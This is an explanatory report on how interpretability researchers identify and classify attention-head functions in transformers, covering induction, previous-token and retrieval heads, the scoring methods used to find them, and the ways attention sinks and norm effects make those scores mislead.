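# How researchers identify and classify the functions of attention heads

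## What is an attention head, and what counts as its function?

An attention head is one of many parallel units that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses to move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study because it is small, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Every head has the same design and starts training with random weights. After training, many behave regularly enough that researchers have given them names. Some attend to the previous word, some attend to an earlier copy of the current word, and others copy people's names into the prediction.

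The researchers who assign these names mostly work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. They score where a head attends, multiply out its weights, remove it and measure how the predictions change, or swap the signals that pass between heads. These methods can give conflicting results for the same head, partly because researchers use the word "function" for the different things they measure.

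### One head, step by step

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each attention layer reads from the stream and adds the outputs of its heads to it. An MLP layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then does the same. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers influence one another only through it.

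Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ when it reaches the head. The head then computes its output in five steps.

1. It multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
2. For position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, where $d_{head}$ is the length of these vectors. A large score means that query and key match well.
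3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:
$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_{head}})}$$
4. It mixes the values in those proportions: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the mix by an output matrix, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The full table of weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern.

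Textbook descriptions join the mixes from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals a plain sum, with each head using its own block of the large matrix. The point matters for everything that follows, because it means a single head has an output of its own, which a researcher can inspect or take away. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. The equations here leave it out.)

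### The QK and OV circuits

The four matrices work in two pairs. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$. This product, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The head's output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit. A token at position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

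In the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the residual stream typically had 768 dimensions and each head worked with 64. So $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and $W_O$ has 768 rows and 64 columns. The products $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are both 768 by 768, but their rank, the number of independent directions their outputs can span, is at most 64, or $d_{head}$ in general. $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ can't restore the lost information when it expands them back to 768. $W_{QK}$ has the same limit because the query and key meet in a dot product of only 64 terms. A head therefore reads from a small subspace of the residual stream and writes to another, and two heads in the same layer can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap.

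Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment about models without MLP layers to argue that the two circuits can be studied separately. If we run such a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. Layer normalisation aside, all the nonlinearity is therefore in computing the attention patterns. This separation also lets researchers analyse a head without running it on any text, for instance through the eigenvalues of its matrices.

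### A worked example

In this example, a head with $d_{head} = 2$ processes the three tokens "red fox red" and computes its output at the third position, where the model must predict the next token. All the numbers are invented.

| Position | Token | Score from position 3 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | fox | 2.08 | 0.8 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | red | 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) |

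The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 8 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. The mix of values is then 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 1.6).

Multiplying this vector by $W_O$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives the head's contribution to the logits. Suppose these two matrices together raise the logit of "fox" by 1.5 times the second number, and change the logit of "red" by the first number minus half the second. The head then adds 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 to "fox" and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 to "red". The gap between the two logits widens by 3, which multiplies the odds of "fox" against "red" by about 20.

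If the OV circuit stays the same but the QK circuit puts the 0.8 on the third token and 0.1 on each of the others, the mix becomes (0.9, 0.2), and the head adds 0.3 to "fox" and 0.8 to "red". Flipping the sign of $W_O$ in the original example leaves the attention pattern unchanged, but the head then subtracts 2.4 from "fox".

These figures measure only the head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logits. The total effect can be quite different if that output also changes what later layers compute.

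### Attention sinks

Since the weights in each row sum to 1, a head must assign all of its weight even when no earlier token matches the query. In language models, that weight very often goes to the first token. A token that receives a head's weight when the head has little to contribute is called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averaged attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens and found that, in every layer except the bottom two, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first.

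Heavy attention to a sink does little harm if the sink's value vector is short, because a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Its keys are small too, but they still attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and the little information it carries, so high attention alone isn't enough.

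### How researchers number heads, and which heads share weights

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its place in the layer. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero, so the heads in GPT-2 small run from 0.0 to 11.11.

In newer models, the heads in a layer are less separate than this numbering implies. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and one set of values. They wanted to speed up text generation, which requires loading all the stored keys and values from memory for every new token. Sharing leaves fewer to load. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models now use the scheme, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes a model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that has 32 heads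 and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so four heads share each set.

Each of those four heads has its own queries, attention pattern and output matrix, and the layer's output still splits exactly into one contribution per head. So it still makes sense to ask what a single head does. But all four heads get the same value vector from a given token, and a researcher who edits a shared key changes all four attention patterns.

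### Three types of head

This report uses three types of attention head as examples throughout. To illustrate them, we use a head computing its output at the second "red" in the text "red fox ran and red".

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, here "and". A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, here the first "red". An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, here "fox", and raises that token's logit. In GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 as duplicate-token heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads.

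The induction head differs from the others because its definition covers its effect on the logits as well as where it attends. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) test for both in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, using repeated sequences of random tokens. The random tokens rule out heads that attend to whatever would plausibly come next without using the repetition.

An induction head also depends on a head in an earlier layer. The token "fox" doesn't itself contain the information that "red" came before it, so a previous-token head has to write that information into the residual stream at "fox". It then becomes part of the induction head's key, which the query at the second "red" can match. This is why single-layer models don't form induction heads.

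None of these types has a sharp boundary. Olsson and colleagues found that their measurements form a continuum, though with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Any label therefore depends on a cutoff. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), halving or doubling three such cutoffs changed between 7 and 35 percent of the labels. The meanings of the names also vary. In that paper's tables, "induction" refers to heads with the duplicate-token pattern, and only 100 of the 1,088 heads examined show the induction pattern as defined above.

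### Four senses of "function"

A head's "function" can mean where it attends, what it writes once it attends there, what it contributes to a particular task and which later components use its output, or what the model can no longer do when the head is removed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a coarser distinction, between what causes a component to activate and what happens afterwards, and recommends describing both. For heads, what happens afterwards needs to be divided further, because a head can write something that nothing later uses or that another head also supplies.

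All four answers differ for a hypothetical head, 5.3. It has the attention weights of the worked example, putting 0.8 on "fox" at the second "red", and it does the same for any repeated pair of tokens. Its attention pattern is therefore that of an induction head. But its OV circuit discards the token's identity and passes on only its position, so it writes something like "position 2" and changes neither logit. When the model has to choose between two names, one of which has occurred twice, a later head uses the position from 5.3 to avoid attending to the repeated name, so 5.3 helps suppress that name. If head 5.7 writes the same signal, a researcher who removes 5.3 sees no drop in accuracy and could reasonably conclude that 5.3 is useless.

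Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that introduces two people, Mary and John, and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass both tests for induction on random tokens. In this task, though, their output mainly marks the position of the repeated name, and other heads use that information to steer attention away from the name. Wang and colleagues didn't establish how the heads encode the position.

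The same circuit shows that heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but *lower* those names' logits, like the flipped $W_O$ in the worked example. Attention sinks can also have similar attention patterns but write different outputs. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that image-processing transformers contain both sinks with near-zero values, which add almost nothing, and sinks with values of ordinary size, which add nearly the same vector to every position.

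The effect of removing a head can understate its role in a task. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the heads that copy the correct name, the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent, because heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

All four answers also depend on the text the model is given. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* labels heads using inputs from the task under study. Some heads behave in unrelated ways on different kinds of text, and researchers call these heads polysemantic.

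## How do attention-pattern scores detect a head type?

The quickest way to look for a type of head is to specify where such a head should attend, then measure how much of each head's attention goes there. A researcher chooses a text, marks the key position where the head should attend for each query position, runs the model and averages the weight that each head puts on the marked keys. The heads with the highest averages are candidates for that type. Because the model computes every attention pattern in an ordinary run, a single pass is enough to score all of its heads.

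Finding out what a head writes takes a separate test.

### Three scores on one random sequence

The standard test text is a list of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of the list. In the second half, the token at position $i$ also stands at position $i-n$. A previous-token head should therefore attend to position $i-1$, a duplicate-token head to $i-n$, and an induction head to $i-n+1$, the position just after the earlier occurrence. Averaging over the second half gives three scores:

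$$S_{previous} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1} \qquad S_{duplicate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n} \qquad S_{prefix} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The last of these is the prefix-matching score, which some papers call the induction score. All three scores range from 0 to 1. The averages exclude the first half of the sequence because no token there repeats an earlier one.

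For the text "cup sky ten cup sky ten", with $n = 3$, a hypothetical head has the following attention weights at the last three positions. The prefix-matching targets are in bold.

| Query | 1 cup | 2 sky | 3 ten | 4 cup | 5 sky | 6 ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cup | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| 5 sky | 0 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 6 ten | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

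The prefix-matching score is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6. The duplicate-token targets are keys 1, 2 and 3, which each receive 0.2 attention, so the duplicate-token score is 0.2. The previous-token targets are keys 3, 4 and 5, which give a score of 0.1. The head looks like an induction head that also weakly follows the duplicate-token pattern.

The smallest $n$ that works is 3, because $i-1$ and $i-n+1$ are the same position when $n = 2$. But 3 is still too small for real use, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position available to it would score about 0.21 on all three measures. With $n = 50$, the same head scores about 0.014, so a score of 0.2 is well above what even attention would produce.

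Repeating a sequence of random tokens rules out heads that guess a plausible continuation, and it also keeps the targets of different head types separate. In "very very good", the earlier copy of the second "very" is also the previous token, so attention to it would count towards two head types. The researcher built the repetition and knows every target in advance, so nobody has to annotate the text.

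### How Olsson and colleagues built their tests

To test for prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated them four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. They averaged each score over ten such sequences. They computed the previous-token score by averaging the attention weight on $i-1$ over ordinary text from the training data.

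The paper's wording makes the prefix-matching score easy to reimplement incorrectly. Since a correction in September 2022, the definition has described earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current token, which literally means position $i-n-1$. But the paper then explains that the head attends to the token that induction would predict next, which is at position $i-n+1$.

Four copies also make the averaging ambiguous. A query in the fourth copy has three targets, one in each earlier copy, and the attention weights on them can't add up to more than 1. If we average over every target entry, even a perfect head can't score above 0.5. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used 50 tokens repeated four times and found scores as high as 0.98, so it must have added up the targets in each row or counted only one of them.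 We can't compare scores from two papers without knowing which rule each one used.

Olsson and colleagues paired prefix matching with a copying test on the head's outputs. They ran the model on 25 random tokens, multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on the logits, and subtracted the mean. They set negative values to zero so that only increases counted. The copying score compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 (the head raises only other tokens' logits) to 1 (it raises only the attended token's logit). They left out the start token by mistake, and warn that without one, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores.

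The prefix-matching and copying scores tend to correlate, most strongly among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In small attention-only models, both also correlate well with measures computed from the weights. Crosbie and Shutova dropped the copying test, arguing that heads with little relevance to induction often copy well too. They call their score a proxy and say that confirming a true induction head requires studying its mechanism.

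Target patterns differ in how much of a head's behaviour they capture. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this on two-layer models without MLP layers, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced a head's attention with the idealised pattern and compared the change in the model's prediction error with the change from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on the last two tokens raised this to about 75 percent.

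### The TransformerLens detector

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, part of an open-source library for inspecting language models, applies the same recipe to any text. It compares a head's attention pattern $A$ with a template $T$, a table of the same size that normally has a 1 at each target and a 0 everywhere else. Users can supply their own template or choose one of three built-in ones:

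- The previous-token template has ones just below the diagonal.
- The duplicate-token template has a 1 wherever an earlier token is identical to the current one.
- The induction template is the duplicate-token template with every row shifted one place to the right.

The library offers two ways to measure the match. For a text of $L$ tokens, they are

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}T_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}} \qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{ij}\left|A_{ij} - T_{ij}\right|$$

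"Mul", the default, is the share of the head's attention that goes to the targets. "Abs" is 1 minus the differences between the two tables, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work.

However, the choice between mul and abs doesn't affect how heads rank if the template contains only zeros and ones. A weight $a$ on a target differs from the template by $1-a$, and a weight $a$ anywhere else differs by $a$. If the template contains $K$ ones, adding up these differences gives abs = 2 × mul − $K/L$, where $K$ and $L$ are the same for every head.

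"Mul" and "abs" can rank heads differently when the user excludes the first token, which keeps a common attention sink out of the score. "Mul" then divides by the remaining attention, while "abs" still divides by $L$. Suppose we put a start token in front of "cup sky ten cup sky ten", so that $L = 7$ and the induction template has three ones. Heads X and Y both put all their weight on the start token until the second "cup". From there on, X puts 0.3 on the target and 0.7 on the start token, while Y puts 0.8 on the target and 0.2 on other words.

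| Start token excluded | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attention left over | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Attention on targets | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "mul" | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.00 | 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80 |
| "abs" | 1 − 2.1/7 = 0.70 | 1 − 1.2/7 = 0.83 |

"Mul" ranks X first because X never attends to a wrong word, while "Abs" ranks Y first because Y's weights are closer to the template. X is more selective and Y is more active, so a researcher has to decide which property matters.

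"Mul" and "abs" can also rank heads differently when the template contains fractions. Suppose one row of the template has 0.2 on one token and 0.8 on another. On that row, "mul" gives 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 to a head that matches the template exactly, but 0.8 to a head that puts all its attention on the second token. "Abs" gives them 1 and 0.6, which correctly ranks the exact match higher. The library logs a warning when someone combines "mul" with a fractional template.

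Rows without any target also count, so on the seven-token text with nothing excluded, a perfect induction head scores only 3/7, or 0.43, on either metric, although its $S_{prefix}$ would be 1. A cutoff that suits one score is therefore wrong for the other. In the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 97%* (2025), the function can also ignore a user's settings. If a user passes a list of texts together with the name of a built-in template, the function calls itself on each text without passing on the other settings. A user who asks for "abs" with the first token excluded then gets "mul" with nothing excluded, and no warning.

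Recent papers keep the basic test and mostly vary the sample. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats 50 random tokens and averages over four random seeds. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) computes its induction score with TransformerLens, averages over 1,000 random sequences and divides by the total attention, as "mul" does. In 2026 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still used an induction score alongside HeadVis, a tool for browsing heads, but noted that the score detects only exact repeats of a token, not looser kinds of induction.

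### Scores that need annotated text

For many proposed head types, researchers cannot build a target from random tokens. Testing for a head that links verbs to their objects, for example, requires real sentences in which a person or a program has marked the verbs and objects.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, classified heads by their attention patterns before induction heads had a name. They studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French, and looked at the encoder, which reads the English sentence and whose heads can attend both forwards and backwards. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time, a test that needs no annotation. In practice, that position was the word just before or just after.

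In one study, researchers looked for syntactic heads by using the CoreNLP parser to label grammatical relations in a large set of sentences. They then counted how often a head's largest attention weight linked two words in a given relation. A high count can be misleading, because English word order is so regular that a head could score well by always attending one word to the left. The researchers compared each head with a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for the relation, and required the head to be at least 10 percent more accurate.

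The baseline matters a great deal in judging a head's accuracy. In the English–Russian model trained on the WMT corpus, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the baseline. The best head for getting from a noun to its adjective was right 74 percent of the time, but the baseline reached 72 percent. The training text mattered as well. For verbs and their subjects, the best head reached 45 percent against a baseline of 35 percent in the WMT model, and 77 percent against 45 percent in a model trained on film subtitles. The parser's output is also a prediction, so its errors affect these figures.

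Voita and colleagues counted how often the target got the largest weight, while the random-token scores average the weight. A head that always puts 0.4 on the target and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens scores 1 by counting and 0.4 by averaging. If it puts the other 0.6 on a sink, the average stays at 0.4 but the count drops to zero. Voita and colleagues partly avoided this problem by ignoring attention to the end-of-sentence symbol.

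### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, also count largest weights but tie the count to what the model writes. They use the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

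As the model generates its answer, a head copies a token if two conditions hold. The token must belong to the needle, and the head's largest weight must fall on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues hid each of three needles at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths, between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. Each head's final score is its average over these tests, about 600 per model.

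Unlike prefix matching, the score depends on the model's output, since it counts attention to a token only when the model then produces that token. But it doesn't measure whether the head caused that output, so a head that attends to "sandwich" gets full credit even if other heads raise the word's logit. The average also hides the difference between heads that copy a little in every test and heads that copy a lot in a few, so Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copies at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B extended to long texts, 12 heads did so in every test.

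Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) use the same score, with adjustments, in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They translated the needles into other languages and hid them in Wikipedia text, again with 600 tests. They also adapted the score for questions whose answer is in a different language from the needle. The generated token then can't be identical to the attended one, so a second language model marks which needle tokens correspond to it. On English-to-Chinese examples annotated by humans, that model found 89 percent of the true matches, but only 67 percent of the matches it proposed were right. The new score ranks largely different heads at the top. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two scores' top 15 heads for English have only 2 in common.

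### Choosing a threshold

The number of heads on a published list can depend more on the researcher's cutoff than on the model. Wu and colleagues set theirs at 0.1. In their models, 45 to 73 percent of heads scored zero and 25 to 52 percent scored between 0 and 0.1, so most heads that ever copy anything fall below the cutoff.

Patel and colleagues used 0.01 and attributed this definition to Wu and colleagues, whose cutoff was ten times higher.

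| Source | Models | Rule | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | four model families | above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Wu and colleagues | the same | above 0 | 27–55% |
| Patel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | at least 0.01 | 203 of 784 (26%) |
| Patel and colleagues | Phi3.5 3B | at least 0.01 | 212 of 1,024 (21%) |
| Patel and colleagues | Llama3.1 8B | at least 0.01 | 183 of 1,024 (18%) |

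The cutoff doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two papers use different models and Patel and colleagues count a head if it passes in any of five languages. But "retrieval head" covers a much larger group in the later paper. Only 3 to 8 percent of heads exceed 0.1 on Patel and colleagues' cross-language score.

Other researchers select the top-ranked heads instead of using a fixed score cutoff. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes retrieval heads as those with the highest scores. Crosbie and Shutova selected the top 1 percent and top 3 percent of heads by prefix-matching score, which is about 10 and 31 heads in Llama 3 8B. About 3 percent of that model's heads score 0.3 or more, so a cutoff of 0.3 would have selected nearly the same heads as the top 3 percent.

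Ranking heads by score makes it easy to remove equal shares of heads from models of different sizes. But some heads will rank highest even if the model has none of the type being sought. A single-layer model can't form induction heads, for example, yet some of its heads will still have the highest prefix-matching scores. Readers can only check whether the top heads fit the type if the paper reports the scores along with the ranks.

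## When do attention-pattern scores mislead?

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right positions on the test text, but not how much information it takes from them or what made the queries and keys match. A head can also score poorly because the test text lacks whatever it responds to.

### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and how much each one contributes depends on its length as well as its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two together. Leaving out bias terms, the size of position $j$'s contribution to position $i$ is

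$$\left\|A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j\right\| = A_{ij}\,\left\|W_{OV}\,x_j\right\|$$

where the double bars mean the length (norm) of a vector. Dividing each of these products by their total gives norm-weighted attention, which sums to 1 like the original weights.

In the following example, two invented heads process a start token followed by "cup sky ten cup". The query is the second "cup", so the induction target is "sky". Neither head attends to "cup" itself.

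| Head | Key | Weight | Vector length | Product | Norm-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | start token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 9% |
| P | sky | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 78% |
| P | ten | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Q | start token | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Q | sky | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Q | ten | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 53% |

P's output comes mostly from "sky" and Q's mostly from "ten". But Q looks like the induction head on raw attention, because its score is four times P's.

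Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of each passage. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not systematically smaller weights.

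They also tested the correction against reference word alignments in a German-to-English translation model. They guessed which German word each English word translates, first by picking the word with the largest attention weight, then by picking the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the second method reduced the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent. An established alignment program had an error rate of 28.4 percent.

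Norm-weighting can also mislead. Suppose a head puts 0.98 of its attention on a start token whose vector has length 0.01, and 0.02 on a target whose vector has length 1. The target gets 67 percent of the norm-weighted attention, but the head writes almost nothing, so it helps to report the length of the whole output next to the shares. Norm-weighting also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both look important.

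### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the most common source of large weights on short vectors in language models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that about 60 percent of Mistral-7B's attention went to sinks, and excluded that attention before classifying the heads.

Attention sinks make an average prefix-matching score ambiguous, just as they do a retrieval score. A head could average 0.1 by putting 0.1 of its attention on the target at every query, or by putting all of its attention on the target at one query in ten and on the sink at the other nine.

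Sinks can raise scores too. If a random sequence of $n$ tokens is repeated once with no start token, the first token is the likely sink. It is also the token that a duplicate-token head would attend to from the first token's second copy. A head that attends only to the first token therefore gets a duplicate-token score of $1/n$, which is a negligible 0.02 for $n = 50$ but 0.33 for $n = 3$.

A head may attend mostly to a sink on one kind of text but not on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text. Setting the head's output to zero made the model significantly worse on the code but barely affected it on Wikipedia. A researcher who scored this head only on Wikipedia would probably call it inactive.

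*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers a reason for this behaviour, using a task in which a model must act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a sink wherever there is no trigger. If we replace softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, a model can solve the task without a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different but compatible explanation, that sinks stop the model from mixing information across positions too much.

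Leaving sinks out of the score works only if the sinks are empty, meaning that their value vectors are close to zero. Fesser and colleagues tested this on image-processing transformers. Setting the values of near-empty sinks to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but removing the contribution of sinks with ordinary values did change them. A score that excludes sinks with ordinary values therefore ignores part of the head's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

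First-token attention is an unreliable way to find idle heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores for idleness on 14 models. For each input, the researchers zeroed the heads that a score identified as idle and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They could zero more than 12 percent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. The best score for 8 of the 14 models was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. Relying on first-token attention would have missed more than 7 percent of the idle heads, since a head can also write almost nothing by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

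### The rhyming head

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked for induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, using a token-matching induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. One head seemed at first to be a standard induction head. For example, at the end of "I'm", it attended to the token after an earlier "I'm".

But in the same passage, the head's strongest attention came from the word "gleam", which hadn't appeared before. The model splits "gleam" into two tokens, and the head was matching rhymes when it attended from both of them to the line break after "dream".

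A token-matching score can't detect this. The template marks a target only where the current token has an earlier copy, and "gleam" has none, so the score wouldn't rise even if the head put all its weight on that line break. Switching from random tokens to real text doesn't help, because the template still marks only identical tokens.

Luger and colleagues then broke down the attention score and the head's output into learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that people can often interpret. The strongest features at the second token of "gleam" compare with literal induction as follows.

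| | Literal induction | Rhyming head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the current token is X | an "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | the token after X | a line break after an "ee" sound |
| Output | raises the attended token's logit | raises the attended token's logit |

This head differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches sounds instead of tokens. Its OV circuit still copies, so after "gleam" the head raises the logit of a line break, the token that followed "dream". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match translations, antonyms, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same position in two lists.

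Tests on random token sequences can miss heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, give the example of "windowpane", which Llama 2 7B splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token. Other heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, attend to "ane", by which point the model has processed the whole word. A list of random tokens contains few multi-token words, so the standard test gives these heads little to attend to.

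Feucht and colleagues therefore put multi-token names into random sequences and measured attention to each name's last token. They also corrected their scores for value-vector length. In Llama 2 7B, the new score correlated at 0.44 with a head's causal effect on copying the names. Removing the top concept heads, which the score helps describe, reduced accuracy at translating lists of words but left the copying of nonsense intact. Removing the top token-copying heads did the reverse.

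### Information from an earlier head

An induction head relies on information that a previous-token head has stored at the token the induction head attends to. In ordinary text, it can be hard to tell which stored information a head is responding to.

In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that one head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word itself doesn't explain this, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a".

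The later head seemed to be responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the head's attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That is higher than the score for Zambia, which supports the mismatch explanation, but it is still far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must also contribute. A more direct test of the stored information would replace "chikumbuso" and leave "Ivory Coast" and "a" unchanged.

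A list of the tokens that a head attends to most can be misleading because the vector at each position can also contain information from other positions. This is especially true in later layers, since more of the earlier layers could have added such information.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Before most of this work on individual heads, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors to make the prediction.

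Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the sensitivity of the prediction to each word was about 0.37. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that attended to "was" instead, kept the rest of the network fixed, and got essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

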